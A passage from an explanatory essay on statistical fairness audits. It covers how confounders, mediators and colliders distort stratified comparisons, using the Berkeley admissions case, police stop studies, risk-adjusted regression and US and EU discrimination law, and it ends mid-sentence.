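Confounders are the simplest case, because an auditor who wants to know the effect of group membership should always control for them. Under Pearl's *back-door criterion*, a set of controls is sufficient if none of them is a consequence of group membership and together they block every path that begins with an arrow pointing at group membership. Controlling for home region meets both conditions in the example. Confounders are uncommon in audits by sex or race, since hardly anything in an employer's files could have influenced an applicant's sex. They are easier to find for religion or disability, which a person's surroundings can affect.

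Stratifying on a consequence can mislead. Between 1992 and 2002, the average verbal score on the SAT, an American college admission test, rose from 501 to 516, but it fell among students in every band of school grades from A+ to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to more generous grading. As grades rose, the best students in each band moved up to the next one, where they were weaker than the students already there. Stratifying on performance ratings carries the same risk. If managers underrate group B, its members will be better workers than their colleagues in the same rating band, so equal promotion rates within bands will be unfair to them.

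Colliders are harder to spot because conditioning on one creates an association that doesn't exist in the full population. Suppose an employer shortlists every applicant who has a degree or long experience, and the two are unrelated among applicants. Everyone on the shortlist without a degree has long experience, so the two are negatively associated there. If group membership and ability both affect who is shortlisted in this way, stratifying by the shortlist makes the groups differ in ability even if they don't among all applicants.

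### Department choice and the change of question

In the Berkeley case, department was a mediator, because applicants' sex influenced which department they chose, and the department then influenced their chances of admission. It wasn't a common cause, since an applicant's department can't have influenced their sex. Many accounts call department a confounder, which is understandable because some writers use "confounding" for anything that distorts an estimate. Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, apply the term to common causes, colliders and mediators alike.

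Stratifying by a mediator changes which effect the audit measures. The *total effect* of group membership is the difference it makes to the decision by every route, including the choice of department. The *direct effect* is the difference it makes when the department stays the same. If recruiters steer group B towards the office and each department then treats everyone alike, an audit can correctly report a total effect equal to the whole 14-point gap and a direct effect of zero.

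The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why discrimination cases often depend on a direct effect. In its example, earlier racial discrimination has denied a Black job candidate the chance to gain qualifications. To find out whether this employer discriminated, we ask whether the candidate would have been more likely to get the job if she had been White with the same qualifications. The total effect would also include the harm that others did before she applied. Whether an employer may rely on those qualifications is a separate question about justification.

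Bhadane and colleagues set out Pearl's two definitions of the direct effect of sex on admission at Berkeley. The *controlled direct effect* compares men and women after assigning everyone to the same department, so each department has its own figure. The *natural direct effect* is the change in women's admission rate if they kept their choice of department but put "male" on the form. If nothing unrecorded influences both department and admission, this effect equals the gap that remains after giving both sexes the women's mix of departments. That gap is close to zero across the six largest departments. Because it is an average, it can hide opposite gaps in different departments, so the auditor should also report the controlled effects.

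### Kruskal's objection

The statistician William Kruskal objected that the comparison within departments might not measure even the direct effect. If an unrecorded trait influenced both where people applied and whether they got in, the men and women who applied to a given department might differ in that trait. In an exchange with Peter Bickel published in a book in 1977, he constructed an example where the trait was the applicant's state of residence.

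The invented figures below show how this can happen. Equal numbers of men and women apply, and half of each are state residents.

| | Men: admitted / applied | Women: admitted / applied |
|---|---|---|
| Department 1, residents | 162 / 180 (90%) | 64 / 80 (80%) |
| Department 1, non-residents | 48 / 120 (40%) | 6 / 20 (30%) |
| **Department 1, total** | 210 / 300 (70%) | 70 / 100 (70%) |
| Department 2, residents | 14 / 20 (70%) | 72 / 120 (60%) |
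| Department 2, non-residents | 16 / 80 (20%) | 18 / 180 (10%) |
| **Department 2, total** | 30 / 100 (30%) | 90 / 300 (30%) |
| **University total** | 240 / 400 (60%) | 160 / 400 (40%) |

Both departments admit women at a rate 10 points lower than that of men with the same residence status. The department totals don't show this bias because both departments favour residents, and residents make up a larger share of the women than of the men in each. In department 1, 80% of the women and 60% of the men are residents. An auditor who saw only the rows in bold would conclude that the 20-point gap came entirely from where people applied.

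Department is a mediator here, but it is also a collider, because sex and residence both influence it. Stratifying by department therefore creates an association between sex and residence that didn't exist among applicants as a whole. An auditor could easily dismiss residence as the hidden cause, because men and women were equally likely to be residents. Splitting the university total by residence alone would also still show a gap of 20 points among residents (88% against 68%) and among non-residents (32% against 12%). The 10-point bias appears only when the auditor splits by both residence and department.

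To address this objection, Pearl argued that the auditor should ask what would happen if everyone applied to a given department, and should adjust for the common causes of department choice and admission. This is simple when residence is recorded. Half of all applicants are residents, so if everyone applied to department 1, it would admit 65% of men (the average of 90% and 40%) and 55% of women (the average of 80% and 30%). The controlled direct effect is 10 points in each department. But the method requires data on the common causes, and the Berkeley tables contain none. Bhadane and colleagues suggest that technical skill in a particular field is another likely common cause.

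A hidden cause can also produce a gap where there is no discrimination, as better-qualified female applicants may have done in Berkeley's department A.

### What the Berkeley data can establish

Bhadane and colleagues asked whether the six-department data could still reveal discrimination if such a hidden cause existed. They compared four definitions of a fair process:

- *Observational*: men and women have equal admission rates in each department. This is *conditional parity*, with department as the conditioning variable.
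- *Interventional*: if everyone applied to a given department, it would admit men and women at the same rate.
- *Counterfactual*: no applicant's result in a given department would change if his or her sex were different.
- *Graphical*: the causal diagram has no arrow from sex to admission.

If there is no hidden cause, we can test all four definitions by checking whether admission is independent of sex within departments. Unequal rates then show that the process is unfair by every definition. Equal rates are less conclusive. For example, suppose a committee tosses a coin for each applicant and admits men on heads and women on tails. Half of each sex gets in, but every applicant would have had the opposite result had they been the other sex.

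With a hidden cause, rates within departments can differ without any discrimination, so the independence test no longer works. Bhadane and colleagues replace it with the *instrumental-variable inequalities*, which Pearl published in 1995. An instrumental variable affects an outcome only by changing some intermediate variable. If sex has no direct effect on admission, it fits this description, with department as the intermediate variable. The data must then satisfy the following condition for each department, and also the version with the sexes swapped:

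*the share of all male applicants whom the department admitted + the share of all female applicants whom it rejected ≤ 100%*

To derive the condition, suppose a department would make the same decision about each person whatever their sex. The proportion of all applicants it would admit is at least the proportion of all male applicants who both applied there and got in. The proportion it would reject is at least the proportion of all female applicants who both applied there and didn't get in. No one can be in both the would-admit and would-reject groups, so the two proportions can't add up to more than 100%. This assumes that men and women don't differ in the hidden trait overall, although they may differ within departments.

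The Berkeley data easily satisfy the condition. The largest sum is 25.8%, for department C, which admitted 4.5% of all the men and rejected 21.3% of all the women. To allow for chance, Bhadane and colleagues drew a million sets of underlying proportions compatible with the data, and none violated the inequalities. They conclude that fairness at Berkeley is "undecidable" from these figures, which a process with or without discrimination could have produced.

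The conclusion is correct, but the test could not have come out differently. A department's sum can't be larger than its share of men's applications plus its share of women's, and the highest such total is 44.4%, again for department C. The data would have passed even if every department had admitted all its men and rejected all its women. Without discrimination, that result would require a hidden cause that made every applicant choose a different department than they would have as a member of the other sex, and the test allows even that. An auditor should therefore add up the two groups' shares in each stratum beforehand, because the test can't detect anything unless some stratum's total exceeds 100%.

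The paper's limits on the controlled direct effect are just as wide. Applied to department A, they range from a rate 84 points lower for women to one 80 points higher.

Allowing for a hidden cause of any strength can also make evidence of bias inconclusive. Bhadane and colleagues analysed records of 5,239 doctoral students at a large Dutch university from 2011 to 2021. The university awarded a cum laude distinction to 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women, and the difference remained after stratifying by academic field. The awards were unfair if nothing hidden influenced both field and distinction, but if something might have, their fairness is again undecidable. An employer could respond to almost any stratified audit by saying that a hidden cause might explain the result, so an auditor should ask it to name the cause, then try to measure it or work out how strong it would have to be.

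### When an earlier step selects the records

Sometimes the conditioning variable has no column in the data, because everyone in the data has the same value for it. For example, a vendor's records may cover only people who passed a recruiter's first screening. An audit of those records is stratified by screening result but includes only the stratum that passed.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants with a score of 1 and 100 with a score of 2. The screening lets through everyone in group A but only applicants with a score of 2 in group B. The classifier then selects all of group A's applicants with a score of 2 and half of those with a score of 1. In group B, it selects 75% of those with a score of 2.

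| | Group A: selected / considered | Group B: selected / considered |
|---|---|---|
| Score 1, after screening | 50 / 100 (50%) | none left |
| Score 2, after screening | 100 / 100 (100%) | 75 / 100 (75%) |
| All who passed the screening | 150 / 200 (75%) | 75 / 100 (75%) |
| All who applied | 150 / 200 (75%) | 75 / 200 (37.5%) |

Passing the screening is a collider because it depends on both group and score. The groups had identical scores when they applied, but after the screening the average is 1.5 in group A and 2 in group B, whose remaining applicants all have the higher score. The vendor's records show that the classifier selects 75% of the remaining applicants in each group, an impact ratio of 1. But it selects group B's applicants less often than group A's applicants with the same score.

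The auditor can correct the comparison in two ways, one measuring the classifier alone and the other the whole process. Controlling for the score shows that the classifier's rate is 25 points lower for group B among people with a score of 2. This can't show how the classifier would treat people in group B with a score of 1, because none of them reached the classifier. Comparing everyone who applied shows that the whole process leaves group B 37.5 points behind. Even if the classifier had selected everyone in group B who passed the screening, the gap would have been 25 points, so the screening accounts for most of it.

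### The dispute over police records

Researchers have debated this problem most thoroughly in studies of policing. Police records usually describe the people officers stopped, but not those they saw and left alone. To look for racial bias in the use of force, researchers commonly compare stopped people of different races while controlling for the circumstances of the stop.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that comparing how often police use force on stopped people of different races gives biased results if race affects who gets stopped. They give the example of officers who stop White people only for serious crimes such as assault, but stop people of other races whatever they are doing. The White people in the records will tend to pose a greater threat, so officers may use force on a larger share of them. An analyst could then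 find an apparent bias against White people.

To measure the distortion, Knox and colleagues distinguish stops that officers would make whatever the person's race from stops that they make only because the person belongs to a minority. Let ρ be the share of minority stops that are of the discriminatory kind. If the circumstances of encounters are otherwise comparable, the effect of race on force among stopped minority civilians is:

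*true effect = the observed difference in rates of force + ρ × the rate of force in stops of White people*

Suppose officers use force in 22% of minority stops and 20% of White stops, and that ρ is 30%, meaning that officers would not have stopped a White person in 30% of the minority stops. The observed difference is 2 points, but the true effect is 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 8 points. The extra 6 points arise because officers would have used no force in those 30% of stops if the person had been White.

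The calculation assumes that the records include every use of force and that officers never stop a White person in circumstances where they would ignore a member of a minority. It also assumes that officers are at least as likely to use force in stops they would make regardless of the person's race as in discriminatory stops. The last assumption is that the analyst has controlled for every difference between the circumstances in which officers meet people of different races. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong and that researchers can't test it with data on stops alone.

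Knox and colleagues reanalysed about five million stops by New York police from 2003 to 2013, previously studied by the economist Roland Fryer. An analysis that ignored bias in stops implied that officers had handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of their race. The corrected estimate was about 56,000. The correction also raised the estimated share of uses of force against these groups that was discriminatory from 10% to 39%. These figures depend heavily on ρ, which can't be calculated from the stop records and was taken from other research, so the direction of the correction is more certain than its size. Knox and colleagues have since published a *Corrigendum* concerning the values of ρ behind one table of estimates, and an *Erratum* about their description of a result in it.

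Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, reply that the problem is less general than it appears. They consider a prosecutor who decides whether to charge people whom the police have arrested. The arrest is a consequence of the officer's perception of the suspect's race, but it happens before the prosecutor perceives the suspect's race. An analyst who wants to know only whether the prosecutor discriminates can therefore study arrested people without conditioning on a consequence of the prosecutor's perception.

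This requires two conditions. The first, which Gaebler and colleagues call *subset ignorability*, is that among arrested people with the same recorded case details, the prosecutor's perception of race is unrelated to any other factor that affects charging. The second, *overlap*, is that there are people of each race with the same case details. When both hold, the ordinary method of comparing charging rates within strata and averaging the differences gives the right answer, even if the arrests were discriminatory. In their simulated example, the estimate is accurate when the analyst has everything the prosecutor saw, but generally not when the officer's report is missing.

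The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In the screening example, Gaebler and colleagues' method would find the 25-point gap among people with a score of 2, while Knox and colleagues are interested in the total effect, which is the 37.5-point gap among all applicants. Gaebler and colleagues concede that their approach is hard to apply when one person makes both decisions, as when an officer stops someone and then uses force. The officer's suspicion may influence both actions, and no report captures it fully, so Knox and colleagues' warning still applies to the use of force.

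A classifier is closer to the prosecutor because it makes a separate decision from recorded inputs. An auditor with access to all of those inputs knows what information it used. But testing for a direct effect of group membership is uninformative if the classifier doesn't receive group membership, because the effect is then zero by construction. Any disparity must then come through the inputs, such as a postcode or a gap in employment, and the auditor has to decide whether each is an acceptable reason for a difference.

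The auditor also has to state where the process begins. Gaebler and colleagues point out that the total effect of race, measured from the moment of a stop, leaves out any bias in whom officers chose to stop. A hiring audit could likewise start when people see the advertisement, when they apply or when the classifier scores them. Auditors can often extend an audit back to an earlier point if they know how many people from each group were present then. Knox and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the total numbers of minority and White people whom officers encounter in comparable circumstances would be enough to calculate the effect of race over all encounters, and they suggest traffic cameras as a source. An employer is much more likely to have the equivalent data for hiring, which is the number of applicants from each group.

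### Reversals that confounding doesn't explain

Dong and colleagues argue that some cases of Simpson's paradox do not arise from confounding, even as they broadly define it, so no causal role for the third variable can explain them. Three of their examples have counterparts in fairness audits.

One case involves chance. Selfish animals average more offspring than altruistic ones in each of two populations (4 against 3, and 2 against 1), but fewer overall (2.4 against 2.6). This could be because the few founders of the more fertile population happened to be mostly altruists. Similarly, a small employer's applicants could be unevenly spread over two jobs by chance. But chance is a poor explanation when the numbers are large. Dong and colleagues discuss an example with 1,200 marbles in two bags, where the probability of such an uneven split is below one in a million.

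Another problem arises when a variable combines components with opposite effects. In an invented dataset, 50% of patients develop heart disease whether their total cholesterol is high or low. But among patients with little HDL, the "good" cholesterol, the rate is 61.5% for high total cholesterol and 57.1% for low. Among those with plenty of HDL, it is 44.4% and 40%. Total cholesterol is the sum of HDL, which protects against the disease, and LDL, which promotes it, so asking about the effect of the total makes little sense. The remedy is to analyse the two separately. A broad label such as "non-White" raises a similar difficulty in an audit if the classifier favours some of the groups under that label and disadvantages others.

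Their third case concerns trends over time. American children's heights and Chinese children's mathematics scores are unrelated in any one year, but both rise as the children get older, so they are strongly associated when six years of data are pooled. Dong and colleagues deny that the year is a common cause, because they don't regard time as a cause of anything. They would treat each year's height and score as separate variables. An auditor doesn't need to settle whether time is a cause. If group B's share of applicants and the classifier's selection rate both rise over several years for unrelated reasons, the pooled data will make the classifier look favourable to group B, and comparing the groups within each year will correct this.

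### Questions to ask about each variable

Before using a variable to split the data, an auditor should write down the answers to these questions, with the evidence for each:

1. **Could group membership have influenced it?** If so, it is not a confounder, and controlling for it removes part of the total effect.
2. **Who or what set its value?** An applicant's own choice, a recruiter's steering and an earlier model's score can produce the same counts. Job advertisements, recruiters' instructions and system logs help to tell them apart.
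3. **Does the audit need the total effect or the direct effect?** A complaint about the whole hiring process calls for the total. A complaint about one decision calls for the direct effect of group membership on that decision.
4. **What else influences both this variable and the decision?** The auditor should look for records of skill, experience and residence, and split by them together with the variable, as in the example with two departments.
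5. **Does it determine who appears in the records?** If it does, the auditor needs the number of people in each group who entered the process, and any scores they had at that point.
6. **Does each stratum contain comparable members of both groups?** Where it doesn't, the data can't show how the classifier would treat the missing people.
7. **Is it a sum of unlike things, or does it change over time?** Separate components and separate years may remove the disagreement without any causal argument.

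## Deciding which differences between groups may count as justified

Suppose an auditor has established that recruiters at the invented employer with the warehouse and the office steered group B towards the office, which turned most people down. Department is therefore a mediator. The complete causal diagram doesn't show whether the employer may use department to justify the 14-point gap. Someone has to judge which causal paths from group membership to the decision are acceptable.

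Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with generated text in *Who Should Be Generated?*. They asked six language models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, so the result looks very different depending on the benchmark. Accurate workforce statistics aren't enough to decide which benchmark to use, because discrimination and barriers to entry helped shape today's workforce.

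Writers on discrimination disagree about which variables an auditor should control for. Some would control for nothing, some for whatever law or expertise permits, and some only for risk or qualification. Others would report the figures for each stratum and leave the verdict to courts. More radical writers deny that an auditor can separate group membership from its supposed effects.

### Comparing everyone, with no controls

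The argument for controlling for nothing is that people's strata can result from segregation into worse jobs, schools or neighbourhoods. On this view, that segregation is part of the wrong, so controlling for it removes the wrong from the measurement. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness*, call a strong version of the underlying assumption "we're all equal". Under this assumption, the groups don't differ in the abilities that matter, so differences in the records must come from unequal treatment or poor measurement.

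A society can also decide that even real differences in risk do not justify different treatment. In Ireland, private health insurers charge everyone on a plan the same premium, whatever their health. Boonen, Fan and Quan point out in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2026) that low-risk customers then subsidise high-risk ones and may have a reason to leave.

The usual objection to uncontrolled comparisons is that the decision-maker gets blamed for differences that arose elsewhere. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* calls the four-fifths rule a crude test that often flags harmless practices and misses harmful ones. Equalizing the groups' overall rates directly can also mean treating applicants for the same job differently. To raise group B's overall rate from 36% to group A's 50% by scaling up B's rate in both departments by the same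 factor, the employer would have to recommend 83% of B's warehouse applicants but 60% of A's, and 28% of B's office applicants but 20% of A's.

Defenders can reply that an auditor can measure a gap without prescribing how to close it. If recruiters stopped steering and group B applied to the two departments in the same proportions as group A, group B's overall rate would rise to 50% with no change to the classifier. This reply is persuasive when the organisation under audit controls the steering or can change how many vacancies each department has. It is weaker when the audit is of a vendor that receives applications only after a client's recruiters have sorted them.

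US disparate impact law starts with the uncontrolled comparison. *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* (Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) describes three stages. The claimant first shows that a policy disproportionately affects a group, typically by comparing selection rates. The defendant must then show that a legitimate goal justifies the policy. Even then, the claimant can win by identifying an equally effective policy with less adverse impact. The dispute over what to control for mostly concerns the second stage.

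### Variables that law or expertise permits

Under the second approach, a classifier must meet conditional parity, and law or expertise determines which variables may define the strata. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, define it with a tolerance, ε:

*| group A's selection rate in the stratum − group B's selection rate in the stratum | ≤ ε*

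"Legitimate factors" are the variables that define the strata, such as the department a student applies to. Whoever writes the test has to choose these factors beforehand, using background knowledge.

Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders (2013), in *Quantifying Explainable Discrimination and Removing Illegal Discrimination in Automated Decision Making*, turned this idea into a calculation. They leave it to the law or experts in the field to decide which variables may explain a difference. They demonstrate the method with illustrative figures for a university with two programmes, medicine and computer science, where women apply more often to medicine, which is harder to enter.

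| | Men: admitted / applied | Women: admitted / applied |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50 / 200 (25%) | 120 / 800 (15%) |
| Computer science | 360 / 800 (45%) | 70 / 200 (35%) |
| Total | 410 / 1,000 (41%) | 190 / 1,000 (19%) |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the rate at which each programme would have admitted everyone without discrimination, by averaging its rates for men and women. This gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science.
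2. Apply those rates to each sex's own applications. Men would have had an overall rate of 36% and women 24%, so choice of programme explains 12 points of the gap.
3. Subtract this from the actual gap of 22 points. The remaining 10 points are the discrimination that the method aims to remove.

The explained part is the same as the composition component in Kitagawa's decomposition. The new claim is that the university may treat this part as justified.

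The averaging in the first step keeps part of the discrimination from counting as explained. Using the programmes' actual admission rates, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, would raise the explained part to 15.6 points. Most applicants to medicine are women, so discrimination against them lowers its overall rate and makes the programme look harder to enter than it would be if admissions were fair. Kamiran and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of closing the whole 22-point gap by adjusting admissions, which would require the university to favour women within the programmes.

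Kilbertus and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, apply the same idea to causal diagrams. They define a *resolving variable* as one that group membership influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if a causal path runs from group membership to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. If department is resolving, the path from sex through department to admission is acceptable, but the path through an applicant's first name is not. An auditor therefore has to judge each path separately.

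Both methods have the weakness that their result depends on which variables are permitted. Boonen and colleagues describe the two extremes for insurance. Conditional parity is the same as comparing everyone if the list of permitted variables is empty, and it amounts to leaving group membership out of the model if the list contains every other input. A company that writes its own list can therefore make almost any classifier pass, as long as the classifier doesn't use group membership directly.

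Supporters reply that the list at least makes the judgement public, so others can challenge each item. For insurance, Boonen and colleagues require a permitted variable to reflect real differences in expected losses consistently across groups, and not to act as a proxy for a protected trait. These conditions can conflict when, for example, a postcode predicts burglary claims accurately but also reveals a customer's ethnicity. The insurer should then try to replace the postcode with the risk factors it stands for, such as the type of lock or the local burglary rate, and check whether the gap shrinks.

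### Variables the employer has shaped

A permitted variable can fail to justify a difference between groups if the organisation under audit assigned its values. Lawyers and statisticians call such a variable *tainted*. Job rank is the standard example, and performance ratings and an earlier classifier's scores raise the same problem.

Suppose an employer hires 100 men and 100 women with equal qualifications, and assigns 60 of the men and 30 of the women to a senior grade and the rest to a junior grade. A classifier later recommends staff for a leadership course, choosing 50% of senior staff and 10% of junior staff.

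| | Men: recommended / staff | Women: recommended / staff |
|---|---|---|
| Senior grade | 30 / 60 (50%) | 15 / 30 (50%) |
| Junior grade | 4 / 40 (10%) | 7 / 70 (10%) |
| Total | 34 / 100 (34%) | 22 / 100 (22%) |

The classifier satisfies conditional parity by grade, meaning that it selects women and men at the same rate within each grade. Overall, however, women's selection rate is 12 percentage points lower than men's, an impact ratio of 0.65. Differences in grade account for the whole gap, and the employer set the grades.

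US courts don't automatically exclude academic rank from pay analyses. In *Ottaviani v. State University of New York at New Paltz*, women on the faculty claimed that the college paid them less than men. Their statistical expert left rank out of the analysis because discrimination might have affected it. The trial court found that the evidence did not show that discrimination had affected rank, so it gave the women's analysis less weight for omitting it. The appeals court upheld the decision in 1989.

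In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), however, the Supreme Court accepted that a claimant's regression could help prove discrimination even if it left out some measurable factors. An omission usually affects how convincing the analysis is, not whether a court may consider it. Both sides therefore need evidence about how the employer set the disputed variable.

An auditor can collect this evidence by computing selection rates for the assignment of grades. In the example, the employer placed 60% of men and 30% of women in the senior grade, an impact ratio of 0.5, although their qualifications were equal. That is a strong reason not to control for grade. The auditor can instead control for qualifications and experience at the time of hiring, which the employer didn't determine. If the employer had assigned similar men and women to the senior grade at similar rates, controlling for grade would be much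 easier to defend.

### Controlling only for risk or qualification

A variable can be a poor justification for a difference between groups even if the organisation didn't assign its values. In *Griggs*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact liability, the Duke Power Company required a high school diploma for certain jobs. Black workers were much less likely to have one, and the Supreme Court found that a diploma did not indicate better performance in those jobs.

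In *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues use a simplified version of the case to show how controlling for too much can hide a disparity. In their model, only employees with a diploma can be promoted, and their chances rise with experience. Black and White employees have the same distribution of experience. Suppose 70% of White employees and 30% of Black employees have a diploma, and the company promotes half of the diploma holders in each group. It then promotes 35% of White employees and 15% of Black employees.

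An analyst who controls for both experience and diploma finds no racial gap in promotions, because the company treats people with the same record alike. Controlling only for experience, which is a legitimate reason for promotion, leaves the whole 20-point gap. Controlling for both tests whether the company used race directly, while controlling only for experience measures the unjustified effect of its policy.

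*Included-variable bias* occurs when an analyst understates a disparity by controlling for variables that should not excuse it. Its counterpart, omitted-variable bias, arises when an analyst leaves out a legitimate reason for the difference. Adding controls can correct omitted-variable bias while making included-variable bias worse, so more controls aren't necessarily safer. Grossman and colleagues point out that by controlling for a variable, a researcher implicitly accepts it as free of racial motivation.

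In practice, most variables say at least a little about qualification, so an analyst can rarely sort them into relevant and irrelevant. Jung and colleagues use *risk-adjusted regression* to avoid having to do so. An earlier version of their work, *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), sets out three steps:

1. Use all the available information to estimate each person's risk, such as the chance that a borrower will default.
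2. Compare decisions between groups while controlling for estimated risk alone.
3. Calculate how much the result would change if the risk estimates were wrong.

A variable then counts only to the extent that it predicts the outcome. If a diploma doesn't predict performance, it doesn't affect the estimated risk and can't excuse a gap. For a yes-or-no decision, the second step fits this equation:

*log-odds of the decision = a constant for the person's group + a function of the person's estimated risk*

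The difference between two groups' constants is the risk-adjusted disparity.

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police from 2008 to 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person has a weapon. They frisked 44% of the White people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The researchers trained a risk model on the frisks from 2008 and 2009 to predict whether an officer would find a weapon. They applied it to about 1.2 million stops from the next two years. The table gives the approximate odds of being frisked relative to a White person's.

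| Controls | Black people | Hispanic people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Estimated risk only | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Using the full set of controls removes most of the disparity in frisk rates, but controlling only for risk makes it larger than in the raw data. Among the people officers stopped, White people were more likely to have a weapon (an estimated 2.7%, against 1.5% of Black people and 1.7% of Hispanic people), so officers would have frisked them more often if they had considered only risk. The full set of controls includes "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some groups but hardly predicted whether someone had a weapon.

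A simulation by Jung and colleagues supports this explanation. They generated 10 million artificial stops in which race played no direct part in the decision to frisk. Among people with equal risk, the odds of a frisk were still 1.6 times as high for Black people as for White people, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people as for White people. In a sample of 100,000 of these stops, the regression with every control showed almost no disparity, while the risk-adjusted regression gave estimates close to the true figures.

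The single figure for each group is still an average over risk levels, so opposite gaps can cancel. In the New York data, officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people at low risk, but less often at high risk. Which of the two groups has the higher average therefore depends on how the analyst weights the risk levels. Officers frisked both groups more often than White people at every risk level.

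The risk estimates can also help with the third stage of the legal test, the search for a less discriminatory alternative. New York officers frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time, so they could have found as many weapons with far fewer frisks by focusing on higher-risk people. Grossman and colleagues studied about 1.5 million stops across California in 2022 and found that officers at several large agencies searched Black and Hispanic people more often than White people with a similar chance of carrying contraband. By following rules based on estimated risk, officers would have found more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial disparities. These results suggest disparate impact, but Grossman and colleagues say proving it in court would require a closer look at how the police work.

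### When the measure of risk is itself biased

Risk adjustment is only as good as the outcome the analyst uses to define risk. Buyl and De Bie raise this problem with COMPAS, a program US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Critics attacked it because its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. Defenders replied that Black and White defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Both arguments rely on records of reoffending, which can have the same bias as arrest records.

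A hiring classifier can also look fair when an audit relies on biased ratings. Suppose half of each group would do a job well, but managers give good ratings to 50% of group A and only 40% of group B. A classifier that learns to reproduce the ratings recommends 50% of A and 40% of B. A risk-adjusted comparison based on the ratings could find no disparity, even though the classifier recommends equally capable people at different rates.

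Jung and colleagues partly avoid this objection by choosing a decision with a clear purpose and a well-measured outcome. An officer who frisks someone either finds a weapon or doesn't, so opinion affects the result less than it affects a performance rating. But officers learn the outcome only for people they frisk, just as a lender learns about default only for loans it grants. If officers notice suspicious behaviour that they don't record, the people they frisk will be riskier than people with the same recorded details whom they let go. A model trained on the people they frisked will then overestimate the risk of those they let go.

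In the third step of the method, Jung and colleagues address this problem by supposing that an unrecorded factor could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Even with this allowance, Black and Hispanic people had higher odds of a frisk than White people at equal risk. To test whether the allowance was large enough, the researchers deleted 20 recorded circumstances from the artificial data, including the ones officers rely on to justify a stop. The resulting error was well within the allowance.

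The newer version instead limits the average difference between true and estimated risk. Jung and colleagues found that an average error of 0.7 percentage points might be enough to reverse the result in the precincts with the highest share of non-White stops. That would be a large error, since only about 1.7% of people carried a weapon. The method allows for missing outcomes and poor predictions, but it assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct for the people subject to the decision. A biased record, such as managers' ratings, would therefore bias its limits too.

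An organisation may also have legitimate aims other than the predicted outcome. For example, finding a weapon near a school may matter more than finding one elsewhere. The analyst can add location as a control, as in the last row of the New York table, but location is associated with race, so controlling for it may reintroduce included-variable bias. The organisation should therefore have to explain each additional aim and show how the added control serves it.

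Some critics would not accept a difference in risk as a justification for a gap between groups, even if the analyst could measure risk perfectly. A software company may require a computer science degree that Black applicants are less likely to have. Grossman and colleagues consider this requirement justified because the degree teaches relevant skills. Someone who sees unequal access to education as part of the unfairness would still consider the resulting gap unjustified. Better data can't resolve this disagreement, because the two sides differ over whether an employer should have to make up for an injustice that others caused.

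### How EU law chooses the pool and tests the excuse

EU law leaves much of this decision to courts. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage compared with others. An organisation has a defence if the rule serves a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Other directives apply similar definitions to sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation.

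A court first has to choose the pool of people it will compare. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. It compared the proportions of men and women in the workforce who met this requirement, which in 1985 were 77.4% and 68.9%. The Court set no fixed threshold. It thought that this difference did not appear large enough to suggest discrimination, but said that a smaller difference could be evidence if it persisted over a long period.

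The choice of comparison pool can determine whether a disadvantage is found, as in *CHEZ* (2015). An electricity company in Bulgaria installed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, where customers could not easily read them. In other districts, it installed them at about 1.7 metres. A comparison within each district would have found that Roma and non-Roma residents had meters at the same height. The Court of Justice instead treated all of the distributor's urban customers as comparable, whatever their district. The company applied the practice by district, so conditioning on district would have hidden the disadvantage.

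There are also limits on who can be in the pool. In *Allonby* (2004), a lecturer who worked at a college through an agency wanted to compare her pay with that of a man the college employed directly. The Court rejected the comparison because no single body was responsible for both people's pay and able to correct the difference.

After choosing the pool and finding a disadvantage, the court considers whether the disadvantage is justified. The main test comes from *Bilka* (1986), in which a department store restricted part-time workers' access to its pension scheme. Most of the excluded workers were women. The Court held that the store had to show that the exclusion met a real business need and was appropriate and necessary to meet it. In *CHEZ*, the company said it was preventing electricity theft and meter tampering. The Court accepted that aim but asked the national court to check whether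 less restrictive measures would work and whether the harm to residents was excessive. An accurate prediction that tampering was more common in the district would not have been enough to justify the company's practice.

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call this case-by-case approach "contextual equality". They argue that developers can't turn it into a fixed rule, because judges make political and moral choices when they select the groups, the evidence and the acceptable level of disparity. A developer who fixes those choices in code takes over part of the court's role. But complete flexibility is also dangerous, because companies could choose whichever measure makes their systems look best. People may also never learn that an algorithm has disadvantaged them, and so have no reason to go to court and ask for statistics.

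Their solution is to standardise the evidence but not the verdict. They propose that organisations routinely report *conditional demographic disparity*, the measure they applied to Berkeley's departments:

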